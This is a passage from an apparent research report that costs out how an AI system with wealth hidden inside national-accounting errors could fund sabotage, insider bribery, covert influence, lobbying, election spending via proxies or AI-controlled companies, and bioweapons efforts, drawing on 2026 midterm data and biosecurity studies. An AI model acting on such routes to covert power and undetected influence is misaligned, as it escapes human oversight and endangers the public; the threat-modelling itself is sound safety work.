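| Clients of lobbying firms, on AI | 2025 | almost $130 million | 0.26% |
| OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia | 2025 | $50.9 million | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September 2026 | $7.5 million | 0.015% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | 0.012% |
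| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | 0.004% |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | 0.002% |

More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. That implies about 14,000 federal lobbyists in all, at an average cost of about $380,000 each. A team of 100 would therefore cost about $38 million a year, or 0.08% of the reference figure. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most people lobbying on AI in 2025, with 91, and Microsoft had 63.

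Lobbying spending in the European Union is of a similar size. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in October 2025 that technology companies and their trade associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions (about $175 million, or 0.35% of the reference figure). The EU figure covers the whole digital industry, whereas the $130 million in Washington covers only AI, so comparing them can't establish which capital is more expensive to lobby in.

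Lobbying is a contest action, because other people usually pay for the opposite result. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national set of rules, drew most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards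 and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, counted only $80.8 million in election filings. The gap probably exists partly because an affiliated nonprofit does not have to report its donors. Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

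Only part of this money went to the races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That is 0.16% of the reference figure, and less than 1% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenSecrets estimates all candidates, parties and groups spent on the previous federal midterms in 2022.

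The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Totals differ because counts cover different groups and dates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. WYSU's total is more than $29 million, which includes spending by other AI and technology groups, such as one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

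Bores came second, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state law and promised to pursue the same kind of regulation. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). WYSU reports that the advertising seems mainly to have raised Bores' profile in a crowded field. If so, the $8 million spent against him may have helped him.

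The networks' records in other primaries looked strong. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

The November general election went worse for Leading the Future, which spent about $10 million on it, mostly in safe seats, and lost its largest bet on a competitive race. The table shows the networks' bets in five close contests. The South Carolina entry comes from Stan, and the other four come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

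| Race | Network | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
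| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Ricketts won |

These results are not a reliable measure of what the advertising did. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most of the Republicans either network had supported in close races lost, along with many others. AI money may also have become a liability. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

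### Money follows likely winners

Candidates with more money usually win, but donors also prefer candidates who are likely to win anyway. The AI networks modelled themselves on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. In Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

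Much the same is probably true of the AI networks' 25 wins out of 28. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. According to Sledge, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) tries to separate the effect of money from the quality of the candidates by comparing races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once. Because the candidates were the same, their talent and reputation largely cancelled out, and changes in spending could be compared with changes in the vote. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, or about $250,000 today, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. At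 that rate, a five-point swing would cost at least $3.8 million, and probably more, because each further advertisement tends to have less effect than the one before.

Field experiments have found even smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. This makes the AI networks' heavy spending on primaries seem sensible, although Bores still lost.

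The outcome also depends on how much voters care about the issue. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. A group that spends millions to make an election about AI first has to get people to think about AI, and may then find that people dislike it, as the industry did with data centres.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972) why interest groups spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much. If a $1 million donation could reliably secure a $1 billion subsidy, companies should keep raising their bids to nearly the value of the subsidy, but in practice they spend far less.

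*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reports that the US government bought about $134 billion of goods and services a year from defence contractors in the late 1990s. People and firms in the industry gave candidates and parties a little over $10 million in an election cycle, which is less than a cent for every $100 of contracts. Lobbying is also a small expense for AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about 5,000 times what it had spent on federal lobbying in the previous quarter.

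Legal limits don't explain the gap. A company's or union's political action committee could then give a candidate $10,000 over a primary and general election, but the average gift was about $1,700. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote, and roughly three-quarters found no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donations are a form of consumption, made for much the same reasons that people give to charities or support a football team. Because this money is plentiful, politicians have little need to sell a vote for another donation.

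Other explanations leave more room for influence. One is free-riding. A subsidy for every chipmaker is worth a lot to the industry, but each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Another is that donors can't sue a politician who takes their money and then votes the other way, so they have to rely on trust and repeated dealings. That would be a particular problem for an AI, since the case for giving AIs economic rights depends on trades that courts will enforce.

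Money can also influence politicians without being spent. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan argue that a group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent, and doesn't have to spend the money if the politician gives way. Suppose a super PAC has $10 million and tells each of 100 legislators that it will spend all of it against anyone who votes against its wishes. If only one defies it, the public record will show $10 million spent on a single race, even though the threat may have changed the other 99 legislators' votes.

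Both sides of the AI dispute seem to have had this in mind. Kovacevich described their spending as partly a signal to other politicians, and White told WYSU that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. Fairshake shows the approach can work for a time. It spent heavily in 2024, Brown lost his seat, and Congress then passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar). It is hard to tell how much fear contributed, since the new president and many members of Congress already favoured crypto. The threat is also credible only if the spending sometimes succeeds, so Brown's return will have weakened it.

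### What lobbying returns

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), which studied a 2004 law that let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The paper identified 93 firms that had lobbied for the law. They spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion, a return of roughly $220 for every dollar. The spending was 0.6% of the reference figure, and the savings exceeded that figure.

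That calculation credits lobbying with every dollar the firms saved. But companies with the most profits abroad had the most to gain, and so the most reason to lobby, and Congress might have passed some version of the law anyway. Choosing a law that passed also matters, because firms that lobbied for tax breaks they never got would show a return of −100%.

*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) compared the earmarks received by universities that spent different amounts on lobbying. Earmarks are sums that Congress sets aside for named recipients. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for the possibility that universities expecting money would lobby more. Each dollar of lobbying brought in $11 to $17 for universities with a senator on the Senate's spending committee, and $20 to $36 for those with a representative on the equivalent House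 committee. For universities with neither, the return was close to zero.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) tried to include lobbying that failed. Her data covered all federal energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and the lobbying for and against them. She used a model in which companies on both sides decide how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but the average return was still more than 130% because the policies were worth so much.

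The two findings are consistent. If a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points, the company gains $2 million on average, but the lobbying changes the outcome only once in 500 times. That is fine for a company that lobbies on many bills for decades. An AI that needed one particular law, such as a repeal of the rules that restrained it, would almost always fail to get it this way.

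Kang's result is the more credible evidence of how lobbying affects legislation, although it comes from one industry and depends on her model of how companies behave. It also agrees with *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and its success. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, and most attempts to change a policy failed regardless of who paid for them.

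Money has a clearer effect on access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. All the supporters were donors, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Those offices were three to four times as likely to send a member of Congress or a senior aide, though a meeting may not change how a member votes.

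Clients pay for personal connections too. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue. Their expertise hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator. An AI could write a better briefing than most lobbyists, but it would have to hire people for their connections.

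### What the law makes public, and who may not spend

American law treats each kind of political money differently. These are the main federal rules.

| Route | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | none | client, issues and amount, every quarter |
| Gift to a candidate | $3,500 per person for each election in 2025–26; nothing from companies | names of donors who give more than $200 |
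| Gift to a super PAC | none | names of donors who give more than $200 |
| Gift to an advocacy nonprofit | none, but elections can't be the group's main purpose | usually not the donor |

A lobbying firm has to register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The rules cover contact with officials and preparation for it, but not general advice or publicity. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that pays a large lobbying firm for help with its message on AI. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not public. The law also defines a lobbyist as an individual, so an AI that wrote to officials itself might not count as one.

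Nonprofits are the larger gap in election law. A super PAC must list its donors, but if one of them is a nonprofit, the list may not show who funded that nonprofit. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to an allied super PAC that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced its own $20 million gift to the group. Anthropic said the money was for educating the public about AI policy and could not be spent on elections. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't disclose its donors.

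Unknown groups can use the same method. In May, a group called the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million of television advertisements in Michigan's Senate primary without making public who was behind it. The group had no record in the state's politics and had been incorporated in Delaware only seven months earlier, according to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election* (2026).

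Foreign citizens without permanent residence can't give or spend money in any American election, federal or local, though they can lobby if they register. Companies with federal contracts can't give to candidates or super PACs in federal elections. Donating in someone else's name is also illegal.

Election law doesn't mention AI systems. It defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other group of people, so an AI probably can't donate in its own right. A human who passed off an AI's money as their own would probably break the ban on donating in another's name. A company controlled by an AI is a harder case, because American companies may give unlimited sums to super PACs, and the rules against foreign influence apply if a foreign citizen takes part in the decision but don't cover decisions made by software.

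Even with these gaps, political spending is far easier to see than the other purchases an AI might make. A $250 donation is one 200-millionth of the reference figure, yet the donor's name still appears in a public database. If an AI donated through a willing person or a company, the database would show the name of that person or company.

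## What have biological weapons programmes cost, and was money the obstacle?

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme cost an estimated $35 billion over about 60 years. That averages almost $600 million a year, or 1.2% of the $50 billion reference figure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had assets of more than $1 billion and spent about $10 million trying to make biological weapons, but failed. Several scholars who have studied these programmes conclude that practical skill was harder to obtain than money. Researchers disagree about how much of that skill AI can supply.

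Acquiring a biological weapon is a threshold action, since it doesn't matter how much anyone else spends. But reaching the threshold takes skill as well as money.

### Budgets and results

All the budgets are rough estimates. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, so governments that kept developing them hid what they spent. The estimates come from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The share is the average cost per year divided by $50 billion.

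| Programme | Period | Estimated cost | Yearly share of $50 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | 1.2% | large stockpiles |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | 0.05% | a small arsenal |
| Iraq | last 5 of 20 years | over $80 million | 0.03% | ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | 0.005% | poisons for assassination |
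| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | 0.003% | failure |

Inflation makes the older programmes look cheaper than they were. The United States ended its programme in 1969, and American prices have risen roughly twelvefold since the mid-1950s. If the $700 million is in the prices of the time, it would be about $8.4 billion today, or an average of $310 million a year. That yearly amount is still only 0.6% of the reference figure.

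The Soviet programme was by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has attempted, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that it employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan costing $1 billion, or $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of the reference figure. The plan was for new weapons and production plants, so it probably left out much of the cost of running the existing plants.

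Converting Soviet budgets into dollars also does not reflect how many people the state could command. Employing 65,000 people at the earlier rate of $140,000 per worker, including taxes and equipment, would cost $9.1 billion a year, or 18% of the reference figure. A private buyer copying the whole Soviet programme would therefore need far more than $600 million a year.

Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet Union got for its money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the results were poor for such a large investment. She says that work on genetically engineered weapons, the programme's main focus in its last two decades, never got past the exploratory phase. But Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of her book, point out that the country produced hundreds of tons of biological agents.

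Money did make some difference. The two biggest spenders in the table are the only two states that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as having succeeded. But they also had more time, more staff and better scientists than the others, so the table can't show how much of their success was due to money.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is a better test of whether money was the obstacle, because it had plenty left. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) puts Aum's membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Spending all of that in one year would have come to 2% of the reference figure. Aum spent only about 1% of its wealth on biological weapons, so it could have afforded a programme many times as large.

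Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the cult's effort the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a non-state group, and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Its members included young scientists and engineers, though most had little experience. The cult did make a chemical weapon, the nerve gas that killed at least 12 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, so its biological programme didn't fail for lack of money or willingness to kill.

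Danzig, Sageman and Leighton investigated what went wrong in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly by interviewing former members. When the report came out, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", while in chemistry trained people can rely more on written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

In the only other known attempt of this kind by a non-state actor, contaminated letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people. The FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, one person with the relevant experience succeeded where an organisation with $1 billion had failed.

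Some of the science has since become much cheaper. In 2017, news emerged that experienced Canadian virologists had reconstructed the horsepox virus for a reported total of about $100,000, or 0.0002% of the reference figure. Any check on purchases that small would have to happen at the seller, for example through order screening.

### What the money did not buy

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the dish, because the recipe doesn't convey how the dough should feel. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, experienced laboratory scientists notice signs that an experiment is going well but can't explain what they are looking for, and some don't know they are doing anything special.

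Egert, one of the reviewers in the 2016 roundtable, explains that her book distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words, but usually do so only when they work together and one of them notices what another is missing. The second kind is unconscious or too complicated to describe, so learning it takes long collaboration. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up.

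Her strongest example comes from the Soviet programme. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute sent one of its weapons to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory received samples and extensive instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, even though the same government ran both sites and the weapon already existed.

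In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a new Soviet institute staffed by leading civilian scientists needed about five years of training from weapons specialists. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such specialists to learn from, told her that they needed about two decades to build up the skill from nothing. She recalls asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon. He said at first that it would be easy, but changed his mind after going through what they would have to know.

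Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan and reached a similar conclusion. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which summarises her work, describes developing a militarily useful weapon as "not merely reducible to money".

Secrecy makes learning harder, because scientists learn by talking to colleagues, comparing results and asking for help, and a covert programme has to restrict all of this. According to Egert, Aum lost some of its practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

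A rich buyer could perhaps get some of the necessary skill by hiring people who already have it. After the Soviet collapse, specialists who earned about $100 a month allegedly received foreign offers of up to $5,000 a month, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. At $60,000 a year each, 100 such people would cost $6 million a year, or 0.012% of the reference figure. But someone hired away from a team brings only part of what the team knew, and skill fades without practice. Most of those who worked in the Soviet programme must now be near or past retirement age.

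The historical evidence has weaknesses. It covers only a handful of programmes, and a successful secret one might never have come to light. Several of the programmes that failed were also badly run, so poor management could account for some of what looks like a lack of skill. Biology has also changed. Eden asked in 2016 whether the argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and AI now raises much the same question.

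### Can AI make up for a lack of skill?

The largest public test in a real laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants could not get help from other people.

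AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI tended to get further before they failed or ran out of time. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit, though it probably rules out a very large one for those models.

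For computer-based work, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). On three of the four sets for which expert scores were available, novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

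*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work, as one would expect if tacit knowledge were the main barrier. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the laboratory trial, complicates that explanation. The study, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, drew on participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notes. In one task, only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. The original data suggested that 56 had got the planning right, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. The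 new analysis found that only 29 had attempted something that could have worked, and that many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. The success rate among people with a workable approach was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may be too optimistic a guide to what everyone could have done with good advice, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. More importantly, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial's main result may already be out of date, though only another trial could show by how much.

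### The disagreement among experts

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that better advice from AI will change much, because novices can't tell when its instructions are wrong, and even perfect instructions would not give them practical skill or show them how to adapt to local conditions. She also objects that studies of AI usually look at the earliest stage of a programme, when the later stages of turning a laboratory microbe into a weapon need other kinds of expertise.

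Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology if Danzig is right that chemists can rely more on written instructions.

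Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects AI to replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The Soviet and American histories concern producing large quantities of reliable weapons for armies, while SecureBio is worried about the minimum an individual would need to cause serious harm. AI may already make smaller attacks more likely, even if it can't yet help anyone reproduce a state programme.

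Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In Anthropic's view, expertise is therefore still the main barrier to new weapons, but a weaker barrier to known ones.

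OpenAI had taken a comparable precaution in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies have a commercial interest in such judgements, but these two led the companies to restrict their own products. Anthropic keeps strong biology safeguards on the general version of its newest model, released in November 2026, and gives fuller access only to organisations it has vetted, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

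Most of these studies examine whether AI can help an unskilled person. But an AI with its own money could try to hire trained biologists. As with other harmful work, the people it hired might report it.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for skilled staff. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. A person who requests an experiment there needs less practical skill than usual. But people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and fixed some of its equipment when it failed, and its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

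## Could wealth too small to show in the accounts be dangerous?

Wealth too small to show in the accounts could be enough for some dangerous actions. An AI system could train a very large model, employ 1,000 people or run a covert influence campaign, each for less than 6% of the $50 billion reference figure. Paying for an action doesn't guarantee that it works. Spending is more likely to succeed in threshold actions, where the buyer only has to meet a fixed cost, than in contest actions, where rivals can outspend the buyer.

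The table lists the costs from the earlier sections. Each cost is for one year, unless the action is a single event. The low and high figures usually come from different cases, so the true range could be wider.

| Action | Low cost | High cost | Share of $50 billion | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying one saboteur | $1,000 | $12,300 | under 0.0001% | threshold |
| Buying secrets from an insider | $4 million | $100 million | 0.008% to 0.2% | threshold |
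| Covert influence campaign | $7.3 million | $12.2 million | 0.015% to 0.024% | contest |
| Biological weapons programme | $1.7 million | $600 million | 0.003% to 1.2% | threshold |
| Employing 1,000 human agents | $70 million | $300 million | 0.14% to 0.6% | threshold |
| Renting 10,000 chips to run AI agents | $263 million | $964 million | 0.5% to 1.9% | threshold |
| One large training run | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 2.4% to 5.6% | threshold |
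| Federal lobbying | $38 million | $5.3 billion | 0.08% to 10.6% | contest |
| Congressional elections | $79 million | $9 billion | 0.16% to 18% | contest |
| Matching a leading laboratory's compute | $40 billion | $50 billion | 80% to 100% | contest |

Some of these figures need caution. Aum Shinrikyo spent the $1.7 million a year listed for biological weapons, and its attempt failed. The $100 million for an insider is a guess at what an employee of an AI laboratory might demand. The high figures for lobbying and elections are the combined spending of all participants. The training costs are for building a model to do a particular job, not for gaining a lead over the AI laboratories.

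### A smaller or larger yardstick

The $50 billion figure is a choice. To show how much depends on it, the next table compares the high cost of five actions with yardsticks ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Action, at its high cost | Share of $5 billion | Share of $50 billion | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human agents | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 chips for a year | 19% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
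| One large training run | 56% | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| All federal lobbying | 106% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| Matching a leading laboratory | 1,000% | 100% | 10% |

The smaller reference figure would suit an economy about a tenth the size of America's, such as France's. A training run there would cost more than half that figure, so it would be risky to assume that nobody could notice it in the national totals. The larger figure is probably too large even for the United States, where the biggest gap between GDP and GDI from 2021 to 2025 was about $340 billion.

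The choice of yardstick makes little difference for the cheapest actions. Sabotage, bribery and covert influence campaigns cost no more than 2% of even the $5 billion yardstick. The choice matters most for large purchases of compute and for politics.

### Testing the three-step argument

Most of the actions in the table cost far less than the errors in national accounts, as the first step of the argument claims. The clear exception is matching a leading laboratory. An AI that set aside $5 billion a year, a tenth of the reference figure, would have $50 billion after ten years, even without investment returns. That would pay for only one year of compute at OpenAI's 2026 level, and the laboratories would keep spending after the AI's money ran out.

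The second step, that sums so small do not show in the accounts, also holds for the national totals of a large economy. One might hope that statisticians could find a small hidden flow by averaging many years, since random errors partly cancel. The discrepancies in US international transactions suggest otherwise. Their average size from 1999 to 2025 was $66 billion, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about $80 billion if the errors follow a bell curve. If each year's error were also independent of the others, the standard error of the 27-year average would be:

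$80 billion ÷ √27 ≈ $15 billion

A hidden flow of $5 billion a year would be too small to detect within that uncertainty, even after 25 years. To detect it, statisticians would also have to know what the average would have been without it.

The third step, that such wealth could pay for a dangerous action, is correct in the sense that the wealth could cover the price, but the buyer might still not get the result. How often the buyer succeeds depends on whether the action has to pass a threshold or win a contest, and on what it requires besides money.

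### When a small sum is enough

An AI needs a certain amount of money to carry out a dangerous plan, and having less achieves nothing. Extra money mainly buys more attempts. Rivals' budgets make no direct difference. For example, if a plan needs 1,000 workers and the AI can pay them, it doesn't matter that Amazon employs far more.

Cheap attempts can make even an unlikely success probable. Suppose one attempt at sabotage costs $12,300 and has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

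1 − 0.95ⁿ

Fifty attempts would cost $615,000 in total and give a 92% chance of success. On this simple view, a buyer with a few million dollars would almost certainly succeed.

Extra money helps much less if attempts can expose the buyer. Suppose each attempt also has a 20% chance of leading the police to the buyer, which would end the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 21%, however much money the buyer has left. Most campaigns would end in exposure after a handful of attempts, so an AI with $100,000 would have nearly as good a chance as one with $100 million.

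Thresholds also fall over time. Even at the slowest price decline that Epoch AI found, work that needs $263 million of compute now would need about $29 million in a year, or 0.06% of the reference figure instead of 0.5%. Hiring people is unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast, so wages would make up a growing share of the cost of plans that need both compute and workers.

### When rivals' spending matters

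The simplest way to describe a contest is to compare the buyer's spending with everyone's:

Share = own spending ÷ (own spending + rivals' spending)

If an AI spent $1 billion a year on federal lobbying and everyone else spent $5.3 billion, its share would be about 16% of the $6.3 billion total. Reaching half would take $5.3 billion, and reaching 90% would take $47.7 billion, close to the whole reference figure. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $90 billion a year on compute, so the same $1 billion spent there would be a share of about 1%.

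A lobbyist with 16% of the spending may win far more or far less than 16% of the time. Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there was so little money in politics, proposed a formula in 1980 that does treat the share of effort as the chance of winning. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls his model arguably the most popular one for winner-take-all contests.

*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) sets out a more general version. An "impact function" converts each contestant's effort into impact, and each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total impact. The function can differ between contestants, so it can allow for advantages such as old friendships in Congress. The next table shows what $1 billion would achieve against $5.3 billion under five assumptions, with all the rivals treated as one opponent.

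| Assumption | Chance that the AI wins |
|---|---|
| Impact equals spending | 16% |
| Impact is the square root of spending, so large budgets are partly wasted | 30% |
| Impact is the square of spending, so large budgets dominate | 3% |
| Impact equals spending, but rivals' connections are worth another $5 billion | 9% |
| Impact equals spending, but 60% of the time nobody wins | 6% |

The last row may be the most realistic for lobbying, because most attempts to change a policy in Washington fail, whoever pays for them. The 60% figure is only an illustration.

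The general formula rests on two assumptions, and both can fail in politics. One is that spending more always improves a contestant's chances, unless victory is already certain. But in the 2026 midterms, advertising against Alex Bores seems to have raised his profile, and support from the AI industry may have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. The other is that the relative chances of two contestants stay the same when a third joins. If voters learned that an AI was funding one side, they might well turn against that side but not the other.

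The AI's share of lobbying spending also depends heavily on which rivals are counted. The $5.3 billion covers lobbying on every subject, and most of the clients who paid for it would have no reason to oppose an AI. Clients of lobbying firms spent almost $130 million on AI policy in 2025, so an AI that spent $1 billion would account for 88% of the combined total. An AI trying to influence a single bill could therefore outspend its opponents several times over, though it might still lose.

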